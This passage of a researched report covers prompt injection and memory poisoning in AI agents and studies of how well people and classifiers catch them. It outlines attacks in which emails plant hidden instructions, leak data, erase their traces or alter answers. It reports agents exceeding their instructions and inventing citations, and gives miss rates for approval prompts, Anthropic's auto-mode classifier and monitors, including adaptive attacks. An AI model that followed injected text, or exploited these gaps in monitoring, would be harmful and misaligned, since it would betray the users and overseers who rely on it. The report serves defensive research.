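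Attacks generally succeeded less often when the user could see the agent's reply, which suggests that visibility helps a little. But an agent that runs on a schedule often sends no message, OpenClaw does not show its file edits in the chat, and few people open the memory files. The high success rates do not account for spam filters, because the tests began with the email already in an inbox that the agent read. The tests were isolated benchmark runs that put no real users at risk.

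Designers can intervene both when the agent saves the note and when it later recalls it. Torres (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, proposes a defence that does both, with a policy on what the agent may save and a screen on what it retrieves. In the paper's experiments, this defence sharply reduced the success of another memory attack, GhostWriter, while the agent remained useful. Removing memory altogether would be safer still, but users would lose what they want from a personal agent. Gadgil (2026), in *Bad Memory*, likewise calls for defences that protect memory updates without preventing useful ones.

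Whenever a note enters memory, the product maker could also notify the user, with the source of the text and a way to delete it. This notice would come after the injection had worked but before anyone relied on the false note. The software that writes the file would have to send the notice, because the attack is trained to result in the model not mentioning the note. Users would also have to read the notice, which is doubtful if the agent saves many notes a day.

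Users who miss an attack when it begins may see little in the agent's later behaviour to alert them. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher's summary of work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary, describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Attacks that changed the agent gradually, or took effect only after a trigger, could escape tests that examined one step at a time.

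These attacks were all demonstrations, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

### What the user could see, and when

The table follows each attack from the arrival of the email. For MemGhost, it assumes an agent that checks the inbox in the background.

| Attack | Moment | What happens | What the user can see |
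|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The email arrives | The text waits in the mailbox | An email that the user need not open |
| | The user asks Copilot about something else | Copilot retrieves the email and writes internal data into an image address | Nothing unusual |
| | The answer appears | The browser requests the image and the data leaves | An answer with, at most, what looks like a broken link or image |
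| | Afterwards | The attacker has the data | No warning or notice |
| Manus | The disguised email arrives | The text waits in the inbox | An email with hidden instructions |
| | Manus processes the email | Decoding the text runs the attacker's code | No warning |
| | Afterwards | Manus flags suspicious activity | A notice, too late to stop the code |
| MemGhost | The email arrives | The text waits in the inbox | An email that the user need not open |
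| | The agent checks the inbox | It saves a false note about the user | Often no message; the note is visible only in the memory file |
| | A later session begins | The agent loads the note | Nothing unusual |
| | The user asks a related question | The note alters the answer | An ordinary-looking answer that is wrong |

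## The HAT-Lab experiment: how many people notice that their agent has been compromised

A compromised agent sometimes leaves a clue on the screen, such as a misspelt word in a letter or a medical score that doesn't fit the patient's answers. In February 2026, researchers published an experiment on how often people notice such clues. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website whose members are paid to take part in studies. The participants worked with agents on a platform called HAT-Lab, short for Human-Agent Trust Laboratory, and did not know that attacks were built into every task.

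The researchers ran the agents on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had followed the planned attacks in 98.9 per cent of trial runs, because they wanted nearly every participant to encounter a working attack. Their results therefore show what people notice once an agent has been deceived, not how often attackers succeed.

### Nine tasks and what could give each attack away

Five of the nine attacks corrupted what the agent read, three corrupted what it remembered, and one corrupted a tool it used. Some of them go beyond prompt injection. In the secretary task, for example, the agent failed to keep two jobs apart, and no attacker was involved. The last column of the table is an inference from the researchers' descriptions of the tasks.

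| The agent's task | What went wrong | What a user might have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advert changed the spelling of a word | The odd spelling |
| Choose the best candidate | A hidden layer in a CV inflated one person's qualifications | Praise that the visible CV does not support |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire raised the score | A score that does not match the answers |
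| Assess a candidate's code | A comment in the code misled the agent | A verdict that does not fit the code |
| Answer a question with sources | A web page made the agent stop searching and invent citations | Sources that do not exist |
| Suggest a software package | A false guide in the agent's knowledge base recommended a malicious package | A name slightly different from the genuine one |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | The agent copied medical details into the flight booking | The details in the booking form |
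| Review and answer email | An email made the agent send out personal data and delete the traces | Very little after the deletion |
| Compare ways to travel | A false tool description added $10 to a competitor's fare | Nothing, unless the user checked the fare elsewhere |

Each participant did three of these tasks in 20 to 25 minutes. Participants with the cover-letter task first answered questions about their trust in AI and watched a short tutorial, which encouraged them to concentrate on the work as they naturally would. They then received a role and a goal, and asked the agent to write letters for a job advert whose web page contained an injection in white text. The agent returned letters that looked professional except that "University" had become "Universität", and participants could choose how closely to read them.

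The questionnaire later asked how many letters the participant had reviewed in detail, how far they met expectations and how much the participant had trusted them. It then asked whether anything had seemed "unusual or questionable", and participants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Anyone who chose "yes" or "unsure" had to describe what they had seen. The questionnaire did not reveal that one letter contained manipulated content until after these questions.

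### What the 8.6 and 2.7 per cent measure

Before the tasks, 75.3 per cent of participants felt sure they could notice problems with AI, and 75.9 per cent said they often checked its output. In the version with the weakest warning, 8.6 per cent noticed an attack and 2.7 per cent correctly identified one.

The researchers counted an attack as perceived if the participant answered "yes" or "unsure" to the question about anything unusual. This measure is generous, since a person who only disliked the tone of a letter would count. To count as having identified the attack, a participant also had to describe correctly how it worked. This measure is strict, because people can protect themselves without understanding the mechanism. For example, someone who sees "Universität" and corrects it has avoided the harm, even if they blame a faulty spellchecker. The researchers did not score whether participants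 stopped or corrected the agent, so the share who noticed enough to protect themselves could lie between the two figures or below both.

The 8.6 per cent covers only the participants who saw the weakest warning, not all 303. The figure across all three warnings was 14.1 per cent. The 8.6 per cent also seems to count tasks rather than people. The researchers report that 85 participants (28 per cent) perceived an attack and 218 did not, and this share is most likely higher because each person had three chances. "About one attacked task in twelve" is therefore a safer summary than "about one person in twelve". The rate is low on either reading, even though just over half the participants used language models every day and 39 per cent worked in IT or another technical job.

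### Expertise and scepticism

Technical professionals did no better than other participants. With the weakest warning, they noticed 6.8 per cent of attacks, compared with 9.6 per cent for the others. When the agent recommended the malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed anything odd, while 8.1 per cent of the others did. The researchers suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output, but don't question how the agent produced it.

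The evidence for this "expert's paradox" is thin. The researchers report no significance test for the comparison, and they steered the coding tasks towards people with relevant backgrounds, so the "others" in those tasks may have known a good deal about code. The results are better evidence that technical skill gave little protection than that it did harm. They also concern only IT skills, so they don't show whether an accountant checking invoices, for example, would do better or worse.

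The researchers used participants' written answers to identify six habits of thought that lead people to miss attacks. Task-focused tunnelling means concentrating so hard on the job that no attention is left for security. Partial verification means checking the first few results and trusting the rest. Utility override means accepting a known risk because the agent saves so much work, and algorithmic adherence means assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe. Vigilance degradation is the loss of caution after good experiences. For example, one teacher who used to think that AI output needed checking two or three times decided that this agent was fine. Transparency preference means seeing a security warning as a sign that the system is well made, and trusting the system more as a result.

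The researchers believe that these habits build on one another, starting with delight at the agent's usefulness and ending with people giving up their own judgement completely. That is plausible, but a session of about 40 minutes can hardly show it. The tutorial may also have caused some of the tunnelling by telling people to focus on the task.

The researchers contrast these habits with a "security mindset", a readiness to question what the agent does. Participants who found the output inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 6.9 per cent for those who found it consistent. The difference between participants with low and high trust during the task was similar. But these ratings describe the attacked task itself, so noticing the attack may have caused the scepticism. A person who has just spotted an invented citation will naturally report lower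 trust.

Attitudes recorded beforehand avoid that problem, but the results are mixed. The 85 people who perceived an attack had started with slightly lower trust than the rest (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had had bad experiences with AI. In the researchers' analysis of individual factors, however, none of initial trust, confidence or vigilance predicted detection. People who said they often checked AI output perceived 8.26 per cent of attacks, and those who said they checked less often perceived 8.22 per cent. A sceptical habit may help, but self-reports are a poor way to identify who has one.

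### Which warnings helped

The researchers showed each participant one of three warnings. The first was a notice at the start of the session, much like a cookie banner, and only 24 per cent of participants recalled seeing it. The second was a small icon and reminder beside every response from the agent. Neither of these interrupted the work. The third was a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the task until the participant acknowledged it.

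Participants perceived 8.6 per cent of attacks with the opening notice, 20 per cent with the constant reminder and 25 per cent with the dialog box. Correct identification rose from 2.7 per cent with the notice to 17.2 per cent with the dialog box. Interrupting participants therefore seems to help, but they still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks with the dialog box.

The dialog box helped most when participants could easily check the output. Perception rose from 6.3 to 40 per cent in the cover-letter task and from 9.8 to 50 per cent in the search task. It rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in the travel task and from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task, where checking meant finding the true fare or reconstructing what the agent had done in the mailbox. These numbers are rough. The researchers describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results list 183,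 60 and 60, without explaining the difference. In a group of 60, with each person doing three of the nine tasks, about 20 people did each task, so 15 per cent is about three people.

In the experiment, the dialog box appeared when the output was suspicious. A real product could do the same only if it had a detector for suspicious output. If the detector is reliable, the product maker can have the software block the action instead of asking the user to work out what is wrong. The user's judgement is most useful when the detector is unsure, but false alarms will be common in those cases. The experiment did not test how people respond to a dialog box that is usually wrong.

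The reminder and the dialog box also had an unwelcome effect, because participants who missed the attack despite them often reported that their trust had grown. An IT professional said the alert had improved his "overall sense of safety". The researchers recognise this danger, but they also cite high pleasantness ratings as evidence that users appreciate an interruption that protects them. In the dialog-box group, however, those ratings were higher among people the warning had failed to protect, averaging 4.59 out of 5 for those who missed the attack and 3.96 for those who perceived it.

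When asked what would make them feel safer, 61.1 per cent of participants chose real-time warnings. More than half wanted limits on what an agent could do by itself in high-risk situations, and 51.8 per cent wanted to confirm sensitive actions, which works as a safeguard only if people read what they are confirming.

### Whether a simulated attack teaches people to notice the next one

The researchers recommend "security flight simulators", in which people experience a harmless attack and learn from it. They cite the finding that, among participants who had the reminder or the dialog box and perceived an attack, over 90 per cent said they would be more cautious in future. Some also described their worries more precisely, moving from privacy in general to data leaking between tools.

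These are reports of caution. Nobody gave the participants a fresh set of attacks a week later, or even an hour later, to see whether they caught more. The experiment itself gives a reason for doubt, since claims of vigilance beforehand had no relation to detection. The 90 per cent also describes people who had already noticed something. A training exercise has to reach the much larger number who notice nothing, and they were less likely to say that they would change. (Earlier efforts to train people against phishing emails have at least measured what they clicked on afterwards.)

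An earlier study suggests that exposure alone may not change attitudes. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people how willing they would be to let an AI agent handle everyday web tasks, such as checking a flight booking. The participants then did six such tasks themselves, using a fictional person's details, on copies of real websites that the researchers had altered. One alteration was a "fine-print injection", a long privacy policy containing a harmful instruction and a false justification for collecting sensitive data. All but one of the participants accepted the policy. After each task, participants again rated their willingness to delegate it, and their ratings had not changed significantly for any of the six kinds of attack.

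Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign that people trust agents too much, but the participants encountered the traps themselves and never saw an agent act. Many probably did not realise they had met a trap, as the researchers acknowledge, and a person who has not noticed an attack has no reason to trust agents less. With only 39 people, the study could also have missed a modest change. Its clearest lesson for training is that somebody has to tell people what happened. HAT-Lab told its participants, which may be why they reported more caution.

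### Confident supervisors and silent defects

People had difficulty supervising machines long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. A related problem, complacency, develops when a system is usually right and people stop monitoring it closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" of 1983. Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the machine fails.

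Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two it contained a silent defect, so the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The mistakes were planted rather than caused by injections, and no attacker was trying to hide them. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

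Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but they found and repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain these results. However, the extra work was often too general to reveal the problem. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not understand it. An accounts clerk who reads an agent's summary twice has much the same problem if the only wrong item is a bank account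 number that the clerk has no reason to compare with anything.

Skill helped here, unlike in HAT-Lab. Beginners resolved 16.7 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. The two results are compatible because knowing Python helps people find mistakes in Python code, but does not help them notice that a stranger's document has influenced the agent.

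The study also measured detection after feedback, which HAT-Lab did not. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, mainly because their checks were better aimed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since every group received feedback. Participants seem to have stayed alert only briefly after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive. If it holds, it is bad news for users of agents, because an attack will usually follow a long run of correct work.

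### What a fair test of "could have noticed" would need

A company may blame a user for a loss by claiming that the user could have noticed the attack. In HAT-Lab's simulation, people usually didn't notice, but the data and the consequences were not their own. They might have looked more carefully at their own bank account, or less carefully at the end of a working day. The results also don't distinguish people who overlooked a clue from people who had none, because the odd spelling and the deleted emails count equally as missed attacks.

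Researchers could separate the two by showing a second group the same screens, telling them that something had gone wrong and giving them plenty of time. If these participants still could not find the attack, it would be unreasonable to expect a busy user to. If they found it in seconds, the problem would be attention, and a better warning might help. They would surely find the attack in the cover-letter task, but they would probably miss it in the email task unless the product kept a record that the agent could not delete.

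The test would also have to use the product's actual screen. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that a person can vouch for an agent's sources only if the interface displays what the agent received. Many users see only the agent's final answer, and attackers can keep signs of the attack out of it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore counts successful injections that the answer reveals separately from those that leave no trace in it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent's answer gave no sign of it. Entrants produced 8,648 successful attacks, including some against each of the 13 models. They had more information about the agent's work than a real attacker usually would, so the number does not measure how common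 such attacks are, but it does show that a normal-looking answer is weak evidence that the agent was not compromised. Most products also keep a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

HAT-Lab measured only how often people reported a problem in attacked tasks. A fair test would also measure how often they reported one in clean tasks. If participants had called 8 per cent of clean tasks unusual, a rate of 8.6 per cent on attacked tasks would mean that they could barely tell the two apart. The dialog box may have raised both rates, because a person who has just seen an alert is more likely to answer "unsure". Dissanayake and colleagues did include tasks with correct code, so their design could support this comparison.

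False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If a proportion *p* of an agent's tasks are attacked, the probability that a user's suspicion is correct is

P(attack | suspicion) = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Every task in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so every suspicion counted as a success. Suppose instead that, at work, one task in a thousand is attacked, that users notice a quarter of the attacks, as they did with the dialog box, and that they wrongly suspect 5 per cent of clean tasks. They would then stop the agent and check its sources about 200 times for each attack they caught, and would still miss three others.

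## Approval prompts: three experiments on people asked to allow or refuse an agent's actions

With an approval prompt, the user allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it, rather than having to spot an attack somewhere in a long task. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 15 systems that ask for approval while a task is running. Most asked about individual commands or calls. Claude Code, for example, asked about every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), and Manus asked about every terminal command.

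### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from August, reports the largest test of how well people answer such prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

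143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a separate model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

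| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone stopped 89.0 per cent, so adding a person raised detection by about 0.6 percentage points.

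That is less than even an inattentive reviewer might be expected to add. If testers had refused 13.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught 6. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier seem to have looked harmless to people too. (Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so a few confusing ones could account for this.)

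Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention from answering many prompts. However, Anthropic does not report whether it timed the dangerous command at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may just have been those who clicked fastest. Nor does it report how often testers refused safe commands, and HAT-Lab has the same gap.

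### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's customers also approve nearly all permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, puts the share at 93 per cent, and the August announcement puts it at 97 per cent. The company doesn't explain the difference, so it isn't strong evidence that users became less careful.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic considers the rate suspicious partly because users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a user who rejects a plan may only want changes to it. The option for turning down a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

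Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, gives an idea of the consequences. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (some of them the same reports) the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains.

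Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third that they skimmed them, and a fifth that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

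Three-quarters of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. For read-only access, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant approval. These habits are sensible when the risk is an agent's own mistakes, but they leave people exposed to prompt injection, because an agent takes in the attacker's text by reading. A request caused by the injection may also look like part of the agent's task.

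Some said they would never grant certain permissions, including access to sensitive data (61.7 per cent) and to email or other personal information (58.9 per cent).

### How auto mode replaces the prompt

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which uses automated review so that the user is asked less often. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as an opt-in research preview for customers on the Team plan. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, so automated review now reaches many people who are not programmers.

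In auto mode, the software first applies any rules the user has set. An action on the user's "deny" list never runs, and one on the "ask" list still produces a prompt. The agent can read files and edit most of those in its working folder without review. Other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results so that injected text could not reach it. In the clerk's case, the classifier would receive a request to summarise invoices and a tool call to email files to an outside address. It could judge that call without the grey sentence, which it would never receive, because the clerk had not asked for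 any email. However, the classifier cannot check where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel.

A second safeguard, an input filter, adds a warning to anything the agent reads that looks like an injection. The classifier counts as a system-level control because it can stop an action after the agent's model has been deceived. Unlike an allowlist, it has to classify each action, and it gets some wrong.

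The classifier judges each action in up to two stages. The first is quick, gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. With both stages, this fell to 0.4 per cent, but the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had flagged.

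| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, where a real agent went beyond its instructions (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic therefore accepted roughly three times as many misses in return for about a twentieth of the false alarms. An organisation with a lot to lose might choose differently. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up", for example, does not necessarily authorise an irreversible deletion.

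When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets another chance to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually does little harm. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. When nobody is there to ask, Anthropic states that the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. The classifier is instructed never to approve sending private data outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

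Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings in response, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent across both sets. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic acted on its recommendations but gives no miss rates. It also raises a question that more information about a repository will not settle, namely what counts as a user's informed consent when a task runs for hours or days. (Anthropic separately commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection.)

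### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic compared people with its own product and published the result while making that product the default. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, since it sells agents that can work alone for hours and reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The product announcement describing the experiment omits the list of commands and the materials that outsiders would need to repeat it. Anthropic also helped decide what counted as dangerous, and a classifier trained or instructed on the company's idea of danger has an advantage over people who must guess it.

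The setting probably made the testers less careful as well. They were not working on their own code, and anyone who assumes a test environment is disposable has little reason to refuse a destructive command. Professionals reason this way in real work, too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People might refuse more often if their own files were at risk, but a regular user will have answered far more than 50 prompts by the end of a month.

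Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model rather than a person graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends reviewing actions personally when they affect important live systems, so some of the manual sessions may have been riskier from the start.

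Even with these reservations, other testers would have to do far better than these did to close the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent. The experiment cannot show that auto mode beats a careful person. Anthropic had already written that somebody who reviews every action carefully might lose protection by switching to auto mode, and that it is no "drop-in replacement" for such review where the stakes are high.

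### Asking people to write the rules first

Rules seem to avoid both fatigue and reliance on a vendor's classifier, because users decide in advance what the agent may do and software applies their decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea on 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to planning a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by adding travel insurance, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

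One group approved or refused every action. A second group had help from a model that could let an action through or pass it to the participant, but could not block it. The third group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead automatically, ask first or never do it.

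People who set their own rules stopped the smallest share of unwanted actions, 39.6 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent in the group that approved each action and 53.9 per cent in the group with the model's help. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points below the first group's (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the second's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not clearly save time, since participants also had to set them.

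The rules people chose are most of the explanation. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "go ahead". An "ask" rule still shows the user the prompt it was supposed to replace, and these users approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they were asked about. Their "go ahead" rules allowed only another 15.

It is harder to explain why people who had set rules approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, when people without rules approved 40 per cent. Little of the gap arises because people who chose "never" for an action, and would presumably have refused it, saw no prompt for it. Including the automatic outcomes lowers the share of unwanted actions that went through only from 67 to 60 per cent. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because the group with rules answered fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Perhaps having set rules made people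 feel that the system was already protecting them. This can't be tested with Yan's data, though participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

The comparison was not fully randomised, because 19 of the 35 participants with rules joined later, when Yan was recruiting for that group only. But among the participants assigned at random, the gap between using rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

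The unwanted actions came from the assistant itself, with no attacker trying to disguise them. Each prompt accurately described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. An attacker would try to make the request look necessary, so people might do worse against an injection. Some approvals were also reasonable, unlike approving an email that sends company files to a fraudster. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but 98 of the 109 people who saw that request allowed it, and a traveller may well decide that $12 of insurance is worth having.

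Access to private data is a clearer case, because both such actions went beyond the task and "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not know what requests would follow, so keeping the choice open seemed prudent. For the accounts clerk, "ask before sending an email" also leaves the decision until later, while a rule against attaching files to emails that leave the company makes it in advance. Yan suggests that software could propose such narrower rules based on a user's earlier answers, for example allowing messages to a familiar recipient but still asking about new ones.

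In the second group, the model flagged all seven unwanted actions and three of the eleven necessary ones for participants to review, and participants approved 46.1 per cent of the unwanted actions. If the software had blocked every flagged action instead of asking, it would have stopped all seven unwanted ones, but also the three necessary ones, including the booking of the traveller's ride to the airport.

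### Showing the consequence

In both experiments, the prompt described only the next action, which can hide an attack even from a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the clerk's case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An injection in a vendor's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

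To catch this, the researchers built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and keeps a history of every file. If the agent makes a new file *z′* from the inputs *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>k</sub>, the monitor gives it the ancestry of them all:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*<sub>k</sub>).

The report therefore counts as containing raw invoice data even if its name suggests otherwise. Before an important action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. Unlike the rule π(*e*) described earlier, which judges a single step, this monitor judges a step together with the steps that led to it.

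In a study published in November 2026, researchers tested four ways of presenting approval requests to 80 unpaid volunteers. Twenty people used each version, and each person judged six harmless and six malicious requests. The first version gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the recipient and the file. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but also summarised the combined effect in a short statement above the buttons, linked to the evidence. In the auditor example, this statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but did not call the request a violation.

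| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half, mostly because people had more evidence. Organising that evidence by consequence accounted for the last 8.3 points of the reduction, but this effect is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the organised version than with the log. The organised version brought no improvement when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved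 7 of 30 malicious requests with either version.

Compared with the short description, the organised version also doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is malicious and people perform as they did in the study. For each additional attack they stopped, they would refuse about 190 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 15 more hours reading. A company could accept this for a few important transfers, but it could hardly do so for every command.

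Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They ran two small open models on a set of attacks and harmless tasks. Without the monitor, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. When the monitor blocked every action it classified as a violation or unknown, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

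These runs are not directly comparable with the volunteers' decisions, because the cases differed, but they suggest that the evidence that helps a person decide can often let software decide alone. The monitor needs a clear restriction and a complete record of the agent's actions. When parts of the record were missing, blocking unknown cases cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. Attacks adapted to the monitor raised the number of forbidden actions by the first agent from 6 to 12 in 120 runs. The attack strategy was fixed in advance, and an attacker who could keep adjusting might do better.

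### Why the results differ so much

People refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and up to 76 per cent of the malicious requests in the last one, but the conditions of the two experiments differed in almost every respect.

| Study and version | How common the danger was | What people were doing | What they could read | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | A coding task | A command | 13.6% |
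| Yan, approval of each action | 7 of 18 actions | Supervising an assistant | A plain description | 59.6% |
| Yan, own rules | 7 of 18 actions | Supervising an assistant | A plain description | 39.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 requests | Reviewing requests | A brief description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised by consequence | 6 of 12 requests | Reviewing requests | The restriction, the history and the effect | 75.8% |

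The rarity of dangerous requests may explain some of the gap. Reviewers soon learn to look for bad requests when half of the requests are bad, but approving 50 safe commands teaches them not to look. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit would become the main danger if violations were rare. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in their sessions, before most of the repetition, so fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the gap.

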